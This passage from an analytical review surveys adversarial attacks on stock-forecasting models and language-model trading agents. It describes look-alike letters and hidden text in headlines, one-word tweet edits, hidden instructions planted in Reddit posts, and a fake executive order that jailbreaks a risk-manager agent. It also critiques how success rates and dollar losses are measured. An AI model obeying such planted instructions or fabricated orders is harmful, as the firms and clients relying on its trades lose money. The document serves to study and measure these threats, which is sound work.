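Luszczynski points out that maximising error may be of little use to an attacker. Someone who wants others to buy a stock needs the forecast to rise, whatever its average error.

Luszczynski attacked N-HiTS, a neural network that read 100 days of prices and forecast the next 20. The training data were daily prices for 360 S&P 500 stocks, and the test data covered 72 other stocks. The dataset ran from May 2015 to May 2025. The attacker could move each day's price by up to 2% of the stock's median price. The General Slope Attack targets the slope between the first and last points of the forecast, and the Least-Squares Slope Attack targets the slope of its line of best fit. The table compares both with the Basic Iterative Method, a standard attack that maximises error. Slopes are in dollars per day.

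| Attack | MAE ($) | End-to-end slope | Best-fit slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| General Slope Attack, up | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| General Slope Attack, down | 2.23 | −0.0002 | 0.018 |
| Least-Squares Slope Attack, up | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

The standard attack raised MAE by 57% but barely changed either slope. The upward General Slope Attack raised MAE by only 5% but doubled the end-to-end slope. Over the 200 days of forecasts, the expected rise went from about $7 to about $13. Even a 0.5% budget raised this slope by 30%. Ranking the attacks by MAE would therefore place the most misleading forecast close to the clean one. A second network, trained to detect the manipulated prices, was right 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

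These are white-box attacks, and Luszczynski computed each one over 300 days of prices at once, so they too rely on future data. The experiment also didn't include trading based on the forecasts, so the cost of following the false trend is unknown.

### Two attacks from 2020

Goldblum and colleagues tested forecasts over a much shorter horizon. Their models used 60 seconds of order-book data to predict whether a price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. The data came from the first trading hour of each day in September and October 2019, for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Accuracy before an attack was between 34% and 37%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

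For Ford, the attack reduced the accuracy of a simple feed-forward network from 36.6% to 7.2%. The attacker's orders required about $24,000 of capital on average, cost less than $1 and made up 0.4% of the shares on the book. Random orders worth over $2 million, used as a control, lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. Nvidia was harder to attack, and accuracy fell by at most 8.1 points. Its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded less, so adding whole shares changed the model's input in coarse steps.

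An accuracy of 7.2%, far worse than guessing, is possible only because the attacker knew which way the price would go and pushed the model away from the right answer. The more realistic test used a precomputed pattern of orders meant to produce one chosen prediction. A pattern built on the feed-forward network for Ford also worked on an LSTM, a network designed for sequences. Of the inputs the LSTM had correctly assigned to other classes, 40% switched to the attacker's chosen class. The LSTM had seemed more robust than the feed-forward network under the white-box attack, probably for the same reason as TimeMoE.

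In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) tested a trading portfolio as well as forecasts. Their LSTM predicted a probability distribution for each stock's next ten daily prices from the previous 241. The trading rule bought the stocks with the highest forecast gains and sold short those with the lowest. Without an attack, a portfolio with ten stocks on each side gained about 0.96% per ten-day trade in tests on S&P 500 stocks from 1993 to 2000.

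The size of an attack here is the square root of the sum of the squared percentage changes in price. A size of 0.016 allows a change of 1.6% to one price, 0.51% to each of ten prices, or 0.16% to each of a hundred. An attack of that size was enough to turn the strategy's gain into a loss, and some forecasts began to change at about 0.01.

The test's design makes this loss larger than a real attacker could expect to cause. The attacker altered the inputs for every stock and used the actual future returns to decide which forecasts to push up or down. The dataset also ended in 2000 because earlier research had found exceptionally high trading returns in the 1990s, so the clean strategy had more profit to lose than it would have had in later decades.

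### Does forecast error predict lost money?

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising firms buy professional forecasts when a naive model often scores about as well on RMSE and MAE. They measured the profits from using the forecasts and found only very weak relationships between those profits and the usual error statistics.

In a teaching example from The Economics Network, one forecast has a mean squared error of 11 and another has 44,558, but only the second predicts the direction of movement significantly better than chance. A trader who only needs to know whether to buy or sell would choose the second. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues more generally for judging a forecast by the decision it serves, and illustrates this with a choice between two actions when the world can be in one of two states.

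Dang-Nhu and colleagues' results before any attack fit this pattern. They scored forecasts of ten-day returns with a version of CRPS for outcomes sorted into categories; lower scores are better. Their probabilistic LSTM scored 1.00 and an ordinary single-value LSTM scored 1.54. Ten-stock portfolios built from the two models gained 0.96% and 0.97%, respectively.

The comparisons above are between forecasters, and an attack might behave differently. Deza and colleagues tested that directly. Their system scored the tone of tweets about eight S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2020 and passed the scores to DeepAR, a forecasting network that outputs a probability distribution. The system bought at the open and sold at the close if the forecast return for the day was above a cut-off. The researchers then altered the tweet features, keeping each within its historical range, to raise or lower the centre,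 width or tail parameter of the forecast distribution.

For BorgWarner, the clean system returned 4.3% over the test period with a cut-off of zero. The six manipulations are in order of their effect on RMSE:

| Manipulation | Change in RMSE | Return | Damage to return (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail parameter up | −0.5% | −3.5% | −7.8 |
| Width up | +0.6% | 8.7% | +4.4 |
| Width down | +1.9% | −9.6% | −13.9 |
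| Centre down | +2.9% | −4.1% | −8.4 |
| Centre up | +10.1% | −4.6% | −8.9 |
| Tail parameter down | +16.9% | −6.0% | −10.3 |

The manipulation that reduced the return most raised RMSE by less than 2%, and another reduced the return by 7.8 points while lowering RMSE slightly. Over all eight stocks, 39 of the 48 manipulations reduced the return under this rule and nine increased it. The change in error was a poor guide to how much a manipulation reduced the return.

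Trading costs can make an attack more damaging than returns before costs suggest. Pushing up the forecasts for Charter Communications, a cable company, made the system trade on 74.7% of days instead of 40.0%, while the average return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17%. Multiplying the share of days traded by the average return gives almost the same total before costs in both runs. If each trade cost 0.1%, the attacked system would earn about 40% less than the clean one.

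### How much accuracy there is to lose

Daily stock returns are close to unpredictable, which limits how far an attack can reduce a model's accuracy. Let R² be the share of the variation in returns that a well-calibrated forecast explains. Then

RMSE = standard deviation of returns × √(1 − R²).

An R² of 1% would be a good result for daily returns, but it makes RMSE only 0.5% lower than that of a model that forecasts the average return every day. An attack that removed all of the model's skill, leaving only that constant forecast, would therefore raise RMSE by about 0.5%. Normal changes in market volatility move RMSE by far more than that from month to month.

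The effect on trading profit is much larger. For a trader who sizes each position in proportion to the forecast, the daily Sharpe ratio is roughly the correlation between forecasts and returns. With an R² of 1%, the correlation is 0.1, which annualises to a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 before costs. The attack that raised RMSE by 0.5% would reduce this ratio to zero. Reversing the sign of every forecast would change it to −1.6 and raise RMSE by only 2%.

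Directional accuracy has a similar limit. If a model is right 53% of the time, an attacker with no better forecast can at worst reverse every prediction, which lowers accuracy to 47%. A much larger drop suggests that the attack used knowledge of the outcome.

Some models predict no better than a simple rule even without an attack, so they have no useful accuracy to lose. For the software company Autodesk, Deza and colleagues' clean model predicted the direction correctly 46.3% of the time, while always predicting a rise would have been correct 52.6% of the time. Five of the six manipulations increased the model's accuracy. Over roughly a hundred test days, the accuracy of random guessing would typically differ from 50% by about 5 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

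Very short-term forecasts can be more accurate to begin with, so an attack can reduce their accuracy by more. In *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*, Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) tested DeepLOB, a network that predicts smoothed price movements over the next few order-book events. Its accuracy was 77.3% on ten days of unaltered data for five stocks on the Helsinki exchange. Accuracy fell to 51.4% when they added orders of the smallest permitted size at empty price levels, using a fixed rule that required no knowledge of the model or the outcome.

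The cause was the data format. DeepLOB's input is a list of the ten nearest prices that have orders on each side, so one tiny order at an empty price pushes everything behind it down the list. With the same format, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 57.8% when the extra orders were added. When Wu and colleagues gave the LSTM the cumulative number of shares at fixed distances from the current price, its accuracy was 77.5% both with and without the extra orders.

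## Paired backtests: pricing one manipulated headline or data stream

A change in forecast error leads to a gain or loss only when a trading rule acts on the forecast. A paired backtest includes such a rule, so it measures the damage in dollars. Rizvani and colleagues report the most detailed results for manipulated news. They searched more than 25,000 papers and found no earlier measurement of how much altered headlines cost a trading system that uses a language model to read them.

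### One stock, one day, about 8,000 reruns

The system trades shares in ten large US companies: Alphabet, Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Eli Lilly, JPMorgan Chase and ExxonMobil. Rizvani and colleagues trained its price forecasters on data from January 2013 to December 2023, then backtested the system from February 2024 to April 2025 with $1 million of starting capital. FinBERT, a language model for financial text, scored the headlines. The version they used dates from 2020, so it can't have learned how the test period turned out. The clean run returned 19.22% over the 14 months. A version that traded on price forecasts alone returned 7.9%.

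In one example, from 1 August 2024, the news feed held nine headlines, and the language model normally matched eight of them to Nvidia. After the researchers replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes, it matched none. In the other attack, hidden text about losses and layoffs turned seven of the nine headlines from positive to negative and moved their average tone from +0.50 to −0.89. This shifted the seven-day average by 0.2, which can easily outweigh the forecast price change, usually about 0.01 to 0.02, unless the system gives tone a very small weight.

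The researchers repeated both attacks for each stock on each day, for a total of about 8,000 reruns (10 stocks × 420 days × 2 attacks). The number of distinct attacks is probably smaller, because the attacker has nothing to alter when a stock has no headlines that day.

| Result with FinBERT | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on headlines | 99.1% no longer matched to the right stock | 65.6% reversed in tone |
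| Mean change in return (points) | −3.67 | −3.18 |
| Worst case (points) | −17.7 | −17.7 |

The best case with look-alike letters was a gain of 4.58 points. Hidden text lowered the return in 77.3% of trials.

Every attack with look-alike letters changed at least one trading decision. This is surprising because the system's cut-off should absorb many small shifts in tone. One possible explanation is that the count includes decisions later in the run, when the account already held different stocks.

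### Points, profit and wealth

A fall of 3.67 percentage points can seem serious as a share of the clean run's profit of $192,200, or trivial as a share of its final total of $1,192,200.

| Change from the clean run | Points | Dollars | Share of clean profit | Share of final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, look-alike letters | −3.67 | −$36,700 | −19.1% | −3.1% |
| Mean, hidden text | −3.18 | −$31,800 | −16.5% | −2.7% |
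| Worst case | −17.7 | −$177,000 | −92.1% | −14.8% |
| Best case | +4.58 | +$45,800 | +23.8% | +3.8% |

All four columns describe the same runs. A fund manager whose pay depends on profit would care most about the 19.1%, while a client with savings in the fund would notice the 3.1%.

In their paper's introduction, Rizvani and colleagues describe the average loss as a relative drop in cumulative returns of about 3.5%, but they mean 3.5 percentage points, which is $35,000. A relative drop of 3.5% would be 3.5% of the profit, or about $6,700.

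Rizvani and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack can reduce annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points, but their result tables give returns over 14 months. Annualized, the clean return is about 16.3% and the worst attacked return about 1.3%, a fall of 15.0 points. Annualizing also reduces the average loss from look-alike letters from 3.67 points to about 3.1.

### Why one day's news can cost most of the profit

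The worst attack, which altered one day's Tesla headlines, lowered the return by more than using news had raised it. Adding news to the price forecasts had raised the return from 7.9% to 19.22%, and the attack lowered it to about 1.5%. The average attack removed about a third of the 11.3-point gain, although it affected only one stock on one day out of 420. The comparison is rough because the researchers tuned the versions with and without news separately, but one day's headlines can hardly contain enough useful information to explain losses this large.

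Most of the loss must therefore come from later trades. Rizvani and colleagues attribute it to "a cascading effect and a drastic reallocation of resources". The system's design suggests how this works. Because its signals depend only on prices and news, both runs receive the same signals again a week after the attack, when the altered headlines drop out of the seven-day average. From then on, the runs differ only in the cash and shares they hold.

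Limited cash can make that difference last for months. Suppose a system with $1 million puts half its money into each position and already owns one stock. In the clean run, it buys stock A on Monday and has no cash left when a buy signal for stock C arrives on Wednesday. In the attacked run, a false headline blocks the purchase of A, so the system buys C instead. Two months later, A has risen by 20% and C has fallen by 10%. The clean run has gained $100,000 on A and the attacked run has lost $50,000 on C, so the damage is −$150,000, or −15 percentage points. If C had risen by 40% instead, the attacked run would have made $100,000 more than the clean run.

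This is path dependence. An early difference in holdings changes which later trades are possible, and the final result depends on how those trades turn out. The attacker decides whether the system buys A on Monday but cannot influence how C performs over the next two months.

The extreme results fit this account. Both attacks did their worst damage when they targeted Tesla's news on 28 February 2024. Each caused a loss of 17.7 points, even though one attack removes the news and the other makes it look bad. The identical losses suggest that both attacks changed the same trade and had the same effects on later trades, so they amount to one observation. The best case came from altering Nvidia's headlines one day later. Both dates are near the start of the replay, so a changed trade had more than a year to affect others, whereas an attack on the last day would have had no later trades to affect.

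### How much of the loss comes from the hostile text

With look-alike letters, the mean change was −3.67 points and the mean absolute change was 4.46. Losses therefore averaged about 4.07 points per trial and gains about 0.40, a ratio of about ten to one, which looks like an effect of the hostile content.

Another possible explanation is that the clean run was lucky. If so, almost any disturbance would move the system toward a more ordinary return, and the average change would be negative even if the altered text were harmless. Some luck is plausible, because when the researchers replaced FinBERT with nine other language models, the clean return varied from 15.2% to 19.5%, and FinBERT's was the second highest. Its average return under the look-alike attack, about 15.6%, was still within that range.

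Rizvani and colleagues don't report a control perturbation, such as deleting a random headline, that would separate the two explanations. They did repeat key experiments with the stock list in a different order and with other output formats, and got consistent results. Those checks rule out some quirks of the prompt, but the clean run could still have been lucky.

The same group's earlier work on price data is a partial substitute. In *The Ephemeral Threat*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025) studied a system that trades on price forecasts alone. They altered the price data for one stock on one day, by an amount small enough to pass for a transmission error. The attack is fairly close to random noise, because the attacker can't see inside the system to calculate which day or size of error would do the most harm.

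*SAMLAF* (Apruzzese and Rizvani, 2026) summarizes that project's main results. The system traded 38 stocks over 666 days and earned 25% in the clean run. In one example, the altered price had almost no effect on the neural network's forecasts but still changed a trade, which affected all later trades. Over the whole test, more than 60% of the alterations lowered the final return. The researchers note that a wrong trade on the day after the attack can increase long-run profit.

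If a small error were equally likely to help or hurt, about half of the alterations that had any effect would lower the return. The observed share, about 60%, is not far above that, which suggests that much of the movement came from path dependence. The share for hidden text is higher, at 77.3%, perhaps because a false negative headline pushes the system in a consistent direction. But the two systems traded different stocks in different periods, so the gap between the two shares is only a rough estimate of what the hostile text adds.

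The reruns are also not independent, because they all use the same 14 months of prices. A headline altered on Monday and one altered on Tuesday both affect the seven-day average on six of the same days, and may well change the same purchase. The 420 days contain only 60 non-overlapping seven-day windows, and even attacks in different windows can lead to the same later trades. The results describe this period in great detail but are little help in estimating how the damage would vary in another.

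### Ten language models

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the test with the other nine models in July and August 2025. All of these models were old by December 2026. The next table gives the mean absolute change in return.

| Model | Clean return | Days affected, look-alike letters | Mean change, look-alike letters (points) | Headlines reversed, hidden text | Mean change, hidden text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
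| O3 | 16.8% | 8.3% | 0.5 | 40.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 44.5% | 2.0 | 43.0% | 2.1 |
| O3 Pro | 16.5% | 48.6% | 2.2 | 86.4% | 2.4 |
| 4o | 16.3% | 58.9% | 2.6 | 45.0% | 2.7 |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 58.7% | 2.6 | 80.7% | 2.8 |
| 4o-mini | 15.9% | 75.3% | 3.5 | 46.0% | 3.6 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 79.2% | 3.8 | 86.0% | 3.9 |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 79.7% | 3.9 | 85.0% | 4.0 |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 80.4% | 4.0 | 84.0% | 4.1 |
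| FinBERT | 19.2% | 100% | 4.5 | 65.6% | 3.2 |

O3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was by far the most robust. The researchers attribute this to O3 detecting and correcting the Cyrillic letters without being instructed to. FinLLaMA earned the most on clean news but was among the most vulnerable. If the mean changes are all losses, the owner of a FinLLaMA system would gain by switching to O3 only if the chance of an attack during the 14 months were above about 80%. Below that, FinLLaMA's extra 2.7 points of clean return are worth more than O3's protection.

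With hidden text, the share of reversed headlines poorly predicts the change in return. O3 and GPT-5 misread about the same share, but the mean change in return was three times as large for GPT-5. O3 Pro misread twice as many headlines as GPT-5, but the effect on return was almost the same. For every model except FinBERT, hidden text changed the return by 0.1 or 0.2 points more than look-alike letters did, even though the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

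The comparison between models calls for caution for two reasons. First, for all nine models other than FinBERT, the share of days affected by look-alike letters equals the fall in headline-matching accuracy to one decimal place. For GPT-5, both are 44.5. The first figure should be based on days and the second on headlines. Since some days have many headlines, separate counts would be very unlikely to agree for all nine models. The researchers may have reused the headline-test figure instead of counting days in the backtest.

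O3's average change of 0.5 points is also odd. If that average covers all days, and only 8.3% of days were affected, the return moved by about 6 points on the average affected day. But O3's worst loss was only 2.0 points. Either some attacks earned the owner much more than 2 points, or the 0.5 is an average over affected days only, and the average over all days is about 0.04.

### What 27 practitioners considered realistic

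To check whether the scenario was plausible, Rizvani and colleagues invited 83 people in financial technology to answer a questionnaire in September 2025, and 27 did. Twelve worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds, and about half were quantitative researchers. About 70% said using AI for news sentiment or news-driven trading was "somewhat common", "common" or "very common" in their industry, while six respondents chose "rare" or "never".

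Fifteen of the 27 practitioners considered it somewhat realistic that manipulated or malicious news would mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, nine considered it very realistic, and two considered it not realistic. The question covered ordinary fake news as well as invisible edits, so the answers do not show that practitioners expect the specific attacks in the backtest. The answers also do not include estimates of how often such attacks happen or how much they cost.

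Sixteen respondents said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare their news, and the researchers consider tampering inside such a provider very unlikely. An attacker could still plant the text at the original source, but it would have to survive any cleaning on the way to the model. The researchers wrote a small filter that converts the Cyrillic letters back. It stopped every look-alike attack in under a tenth of a second per headline, but it does not cover other look-alike characters. The damage figures therefore assume that the manipulated text reaches the model intact.

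### One changed word in a tweet

An older test used a trading rule that is much less prone to path dependence. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three neural networks that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The attacker reposts a genuine tweet as a quote but replaces one word with a near-synonym, such as "filled" with "exercised", and the model receives both the copy and the original as input.

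The researchers reported three measures:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of originally correct predictions that the attack made wrong. For Stocknet, the best known of the three networks, this was 16.8%, compared with 4.5% for random word changes.
- **F1:** a score that combines missed and false predictions. It started at 1, because the test used only correct predictions, and fell to 0.84.
- **Profit and loss:** a simulated account of $10,000 ended at 75% of its starting value in the clean run and at 43% under attack.

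The account bought equal amounts of every stock that Stocknet expected to rise and sold them all a day later. A wrong prediction therefore affected only one day's return and the money available afterwards. As a result, the 32-point loss comes much more directly from the changed predictions than the losses in the headline test do.

The loss caused by the attack can't be expressed as a share of profit, because the system lost 25% of its money even without the attack. It equals 43% of the clean run's final wealth. This system is a poor choice for measuring commercial harm, because no one would keep using a system that loses that much on its own.

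Hindsight probably also inflates the measured damage. Xie and colleagues attacked only predictions that would have been correct, which a real attacker could not identify in advance. If the trading simulation followed the same rule, every successful attack replaced a right prediction with a wrong one. A real attacker would also turn some wrong predictions into right ones, which would earn the model's owner money. The researchers had also removed days on which a stock moved by less than about half a percent, so the typical prediction in the dataset had a larger gain or loss at stake than usual.

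Later attacks on text have had much higher success rates. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate against financial language models such as FinBERT. This figure can't be compared directly with Stocknet's 16.8% because the attacks were tested on standard sets of financial text, including Financial PhraseBank. Converting it to dollars would require a trading rule.

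### A false price stream that always predicts a rise

Nehemya and colleagues tested their precomputed price pattern on three neural networks, which used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a stock would be higher or lower five minutes later. The researchers computed the pattern from 120 samples taken on three days in early January 2018, then added it to data from the following six weeks. Each weekly test set contained equal numbers of rises and falls, and without the pattern the models were right about two-thirds of the time.

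The attack aimed to make the models predict a rise whatever the price did. With changes of about 0.02% of the share price, the models predicted a rise for more than 92% of the samples on average. Random changes of the same size moved the share of predicted rises by at most 2 percentage points. They still altered 16% to 18% of individual predictions, but the upward and downward changes roughly cancelled out. The attack pattern altered about 40% of predictions, so counting changed predictions would have made it look only about two and a half times as effective as noise.

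Nehemya and colleagues did not measure profit, and these rates are not enough to estimate it. A system that always expects a rise would keep buying or holding the stock, which makes money in a rising market and loses most in a sharp fall. The test included one sharp fall, in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the attack worked least well. An average success rate over six weeks does not reflect this, because it counts a wrong prediction before a crash the same as one in a quiet market.

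### Reward and money in trained traders

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) attacked two such trading programs in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*. The simpler one bought and sold a single share, using minute-by-minute Russian stock prices from 2015 and 2016. The other ran on TensorTrade, an open-source trading framework, with hourly data from 2020 and a starting portfolio of $10,000 and 10 bitcoins.

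In one attack, the researchers delayed the trader's data by one time step, which needed no calculation. In the others, they knew the network's parameters and changed the latest entry in its input. They compared a fast method, which takes a step in the most damaging direction, with a slower one that searches for a smaller change. They also varied whether the attack aimed for any wrong action or a particular one.

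The TensorTrade tests recorded both total reward and portfolio value. The slower method, which aimed for any wrong action, reduced total reward by about 140 million points at its worst but changed the portfolio's value by less than $100. The fast method, which aimed for a particular action, reduced total reward by about 20 million points but lost roughly $2,000. Ranking the two attacks by lost reward would therefore make the less financially damaging one look worse.

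The reward in this program is based on the Sharpe ratio, which can become very large when returns hardly vary. This may explain scores in the millions for a portfolio worth far less. Faghan and colleagues warn that someone who monitors only the reward may not notice how badly the portfolio is doing. Each comparison covers only 250 hourly steps of one price history, so the dollar amounts should not be read as typical losses.

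### Trading costs and prices that do not react

Trading costs can shrink the measured damage if the attacked account has less money to trade with. Xie and colleagues' strategy replaces its whole portfolio every day, but their description of it includes no trading costs. A cost of 0.1% a day would take about 9.5% of the account over 100 days, lowering the clean result from 75% of the starting capital to about 68% and the attacked result from 43% to 39%. The damage would shrink from 32 percentage points to 29, but the attacked account would still be worth 57% of the clean one.

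Rizvani and colleagues charge $0.005 per share and set slippage at 0.02, without giving a unit. On a $100,000 order for a $200 stock, the fee is $2.50, and slippage would be $10 at two cents a share, $20 at 0.02%, or $2,000 at 2%. At either of the lower figures, extra trades hardly affect the result, but 20 extra orders of this size at 2% would cost $40,000, more than the average damage from an attack. One of the lower figures is more likely, because a system that trades often could hardly have earned 19% while losing 2% on every order.

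Using fixed, recorded prices is a reasonable simplification for the system's own orders, because $1 million spread over ten of the largest US companies would barely move their prices. It is less reasonable for an altered headline, because the recorded prices reflect the market's reaction to the original. If an attacker altered the headline at its source, other automated traders could read it too, and their selling might push the price down before the next morning's opening. A system that sold on the false news would then get a lower price than in the backtest, while one that had been about to buy could buy at a lower price a few days later. This backtest can't determine which effect would be larger.

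## Experiments on language-model trading agents: decisions changed and money lost

Those backtests fed altered headlines and prices to models that worked inside fixed trading rules. In a language-model agent, the model decides whether to buy, sell or hold, so an attacker can target the decision directly. Most experiments on these agents report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the decision. Researchers can compute this rate without prices or assumptions about fees, but they define it in different ways, and it is a poor indicator of how much money is lost.

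### Any change, or the change the attacker wanted

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful on any day when the agent's decision differs from its decision in the clean run. The attack program rewrites real news stories every day, for example by swapping the cause of a price move or changing a growth figure. It keeps a rewritten story only if it still resembles the original and gets past a detector, and it more often uses the kinds of change that have altered the agent's decisions before. It also writes an instruction into the agent's prompt to induce a bias such as overconfidence, for which an attacker needs more access than for posting news.

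Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023, the attack changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that small evaluations have wide margins of error, and a rough 95% interval for this one runs from 17% to 39%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because that interval treats the days as independent. The agent stores what it has read and done, so one false story can change several later decisions.

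The effect on returns was erratic. The table includes three general-purpose methods that Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison, and two versions of their own attack, each with a part removed.

| Attack | Decisions changed (of 60) | Return | Damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | – | 23.50% | – |
| AutoRedTrader | 16 | 22.27% | −1.23 |
| AutoRedTrader without the biased prompt | 14 | 39.36% | +15.86 |
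| AutoRedTeamer | 13 | 44.18% | +20.68 |
| AutoRedTrader without the style rewriting | 11 | 21.64% | −1.86 |
| Pliny | 10 | 52.73% | +29.23 |
| LIFE | 9 | 39.86% | +16.36 |

Seven of the paper's nine attacks, counting the versions with parts removed, raised the return. The clean run's return may have been low by chance. Similar attacks changed the return by anything from −2 to +29 points, so a fall of 1.23 points is very weak evidence of harm. The paper doesn't name the agent's language model, but a model recent enough for a 2026 experiment had probably learned about Bitcoin's price in spring 2023 during training.

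*Fake News, Real Crashes* also counts a change in the number of shares as a changed decision. Its main agent trades 15 US stocks and makes each decision in a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that was old by December 2026. False news, commentary and indicator readings changed 62% of decisions on average, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed 14%. Only 4.9% of the changes were to the number of shares alone, and the rest were to the action.

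To check for random variation, the researchers gave the agent its clean input 150 more times, at the randomness setting they used for the attacks, and its decision never changed. That rules out chance as the cause of the changes under attack, but it doesn't show whether a harmless extra item of the same length would also have had some effect.

An attack's success rate depends on whether any changed decision counts or only the one the attacker intended. In 990 runs with invented events such as takeover rumours and failed drug approvals, the agent's decision changed in 543 (55%) and matched the attacker's intended action in 474 (48%). In 60 of the 69 mismatches, false bad news meant to trigger a sale made an agent that had planned to buy do nothing. Those runs count as failures under the stricter definition, even though the attacker stopped a purchase.

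### The choice of denominator

Na and colleagues use the stricter definition and also leave out days on which the attack had nothing to achieve:

attack success rate = days moved to the target decision ÷ days whose clean decision was not the target

When the attacker wants the system to buy, the success rate excludes days on which it would have bought anyway. This works for measuring how easily an attacker can change a decision. It is less useful to an owner who wants to know how many days an attacker could spoil, because the rate covers few days if the system usually buys.

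The table applies both denominators to four of the paper's attacks, all of which aimed for a "buy" decision. The counts of changed days are calculated from the published rates.

| System and attack | Days moved to "buy" | Days that could change | Success rate | Share of all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 team, override sent to the risk manager | 181 | 183 | 98.9% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3 analysts who revise each other's reports, false news | 41 | 48 | 85.4% | 13.7% |
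| GPT-4.1 analysts who vote, false news | 130 | 294 | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 team, trader told to do the opposite | 11 | 80 | 13.8% | 3.6% |

The Qwen3 system looks about twice as vulnerable to false news as the voting system by the published rate, but the voting system is about three times as vulnerable as Qwen3 when measured over all days. The rankings differ because, without false news, Qwen3 already chose "buy" on 251 of 299 days, while the voting system did so on 11 of 305.

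Liu and colleagues' definition would also count days when the attack turned "hold" into "sell", or a clean "buy" into something else, so it would give rates equal to or higher than those in the last column. Their 26.67% is therefore not comparable with, say, the 19.1% success rate of false news against the GPT-4.1 team. The assets, agents and access also differ.

An agent can also look immune on days when an attack has nothing to change. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the attacks had a 0% success rate whenever the agent already owned the stock, because the agent decided to sell in every such case, with or without an attack. The paper rightly treats this as a limit of the test, not evidence of robustness.

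### Retries, chosen targets and warning labels

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two success rates are comparable only if both accurately measure the same quantity. They discuss two attacks on a chatbot, with published rates of 89% and 31%. The higher rate was effectively based on whether any of 392 attempts worked, and the lower one on a single attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

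The choice of stock has a similar effect on trading agents. For each of 22 invented events in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the attack worked every time on at least one of the 15 stocks. An attacker who can pick the stock in advance therefore has a 100% success rate for every event, while the average rates across all 15 stocks range from 22% to 87%. The owner of an agent that trades only one of those stocks can't determine its risk from either figure.

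Results can also depend on how a test presents the false item. By default, the item appeared in a block marked as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, never changed its decision. When the same text appeared at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline, the model changed its decision in 46% of trials. GPT-4.1-mini changed its decision in 70% of trials with either format. A real attacker would not label the text, so the Claude model's 0% rate in the default format is weak evidence of how safe it would be in use.

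Comparing every system with the same clean decisions can also distort the rate. The researchers first scored a team of debating agents against a single agent's clean decisions and got a rate of 74.5%. The rate rose to 83.5% when they used the team's own clean decisions instead. The same correction raised the rate only from 9.0% to 9.5% for a team in which an aggregator checked three analysts' reports.

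### Five attacks on a team of agents

Na and colleagues give the fullest comparison of changed decisions with money lost. Their system uses language-model agents to imitate a trading firm. Analysts summarise prices, company accounts, news and social media, and two researchers then argue for and against buying. Traders with different risk tolerances propose an action, and a risk manager makes the final decision. The test covered Bitcoin, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla on the 61 New York trading days from January to March 2026, for a total of 305 decisions per run. The main model was GPT-4.1, which was already an older model by then.

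Each attack targets one role:

- **Data poisoning** replaces one news article in ten with a fabricated story about the asset.
- **Indirect injection** appends hidden instructions to one Reddit post in ten.
- **Persuasive adversary** makes one researcher argue for the attacker's target whatever the evidence.
- **Objective hijacking** tells the trader to do the opposite of what the analysis suggests.
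- **Jailbreaking** adds a fake executive order to the risk manager's input, suspending the usual risk controls.

Jailbreaking the risk manager worked on nearly every day, as expected, since that agent makes the final decision and nothing checks it. The attack on the trader succeeded much less often, possibly because the intact risk manager rejected many of the trader's altered proposals. Raising the share of fabricated news articles from 10% to 40% increased the success rate for "buy" from 19.1% to 28.4%, but raising it to 80% added only about two percentage points.

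Success rates vary widely between assets, which the averages don't show. False news meant to trigger a "buy" decision succeeded on 54.5% of the available days for Microsoft and 4.9% for Tesla, which the clean system never chose to buy. Some single-asset figures are based on very few days, such as the 100% success rate for objective hijacking in one direction for Microsoft, which comes from three days.

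To check how stable the success rates were, the researchers repeated 31 GPT-4.1 tests three times each on 50 of the 305 asset-days. The rates varied with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, even though the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero. Nine in ten pairs of repeats were within 11 points of each other. The gap between jailbreaking and everything else is far larger than 11 points, but the gap between data poisoning and objective hijacking is not.

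The repeats all used the original clean decisions, so they don't measure how often the clean system's decisions would change if it were run again. They also measured only success rates, so the 4.5 points is not a margin of error for returns.

### What one changed decision costs

Na and colleagues use their single-swap backtest to measure how each changed decision affects final capital. The backtest replaces one decision in the clean sequence with the attacked one and leaves the rest unchanged. The change in final capital, m, is zero if the attack failed that day. They average m over all attempts, including failures, and call the result the signed expected value.

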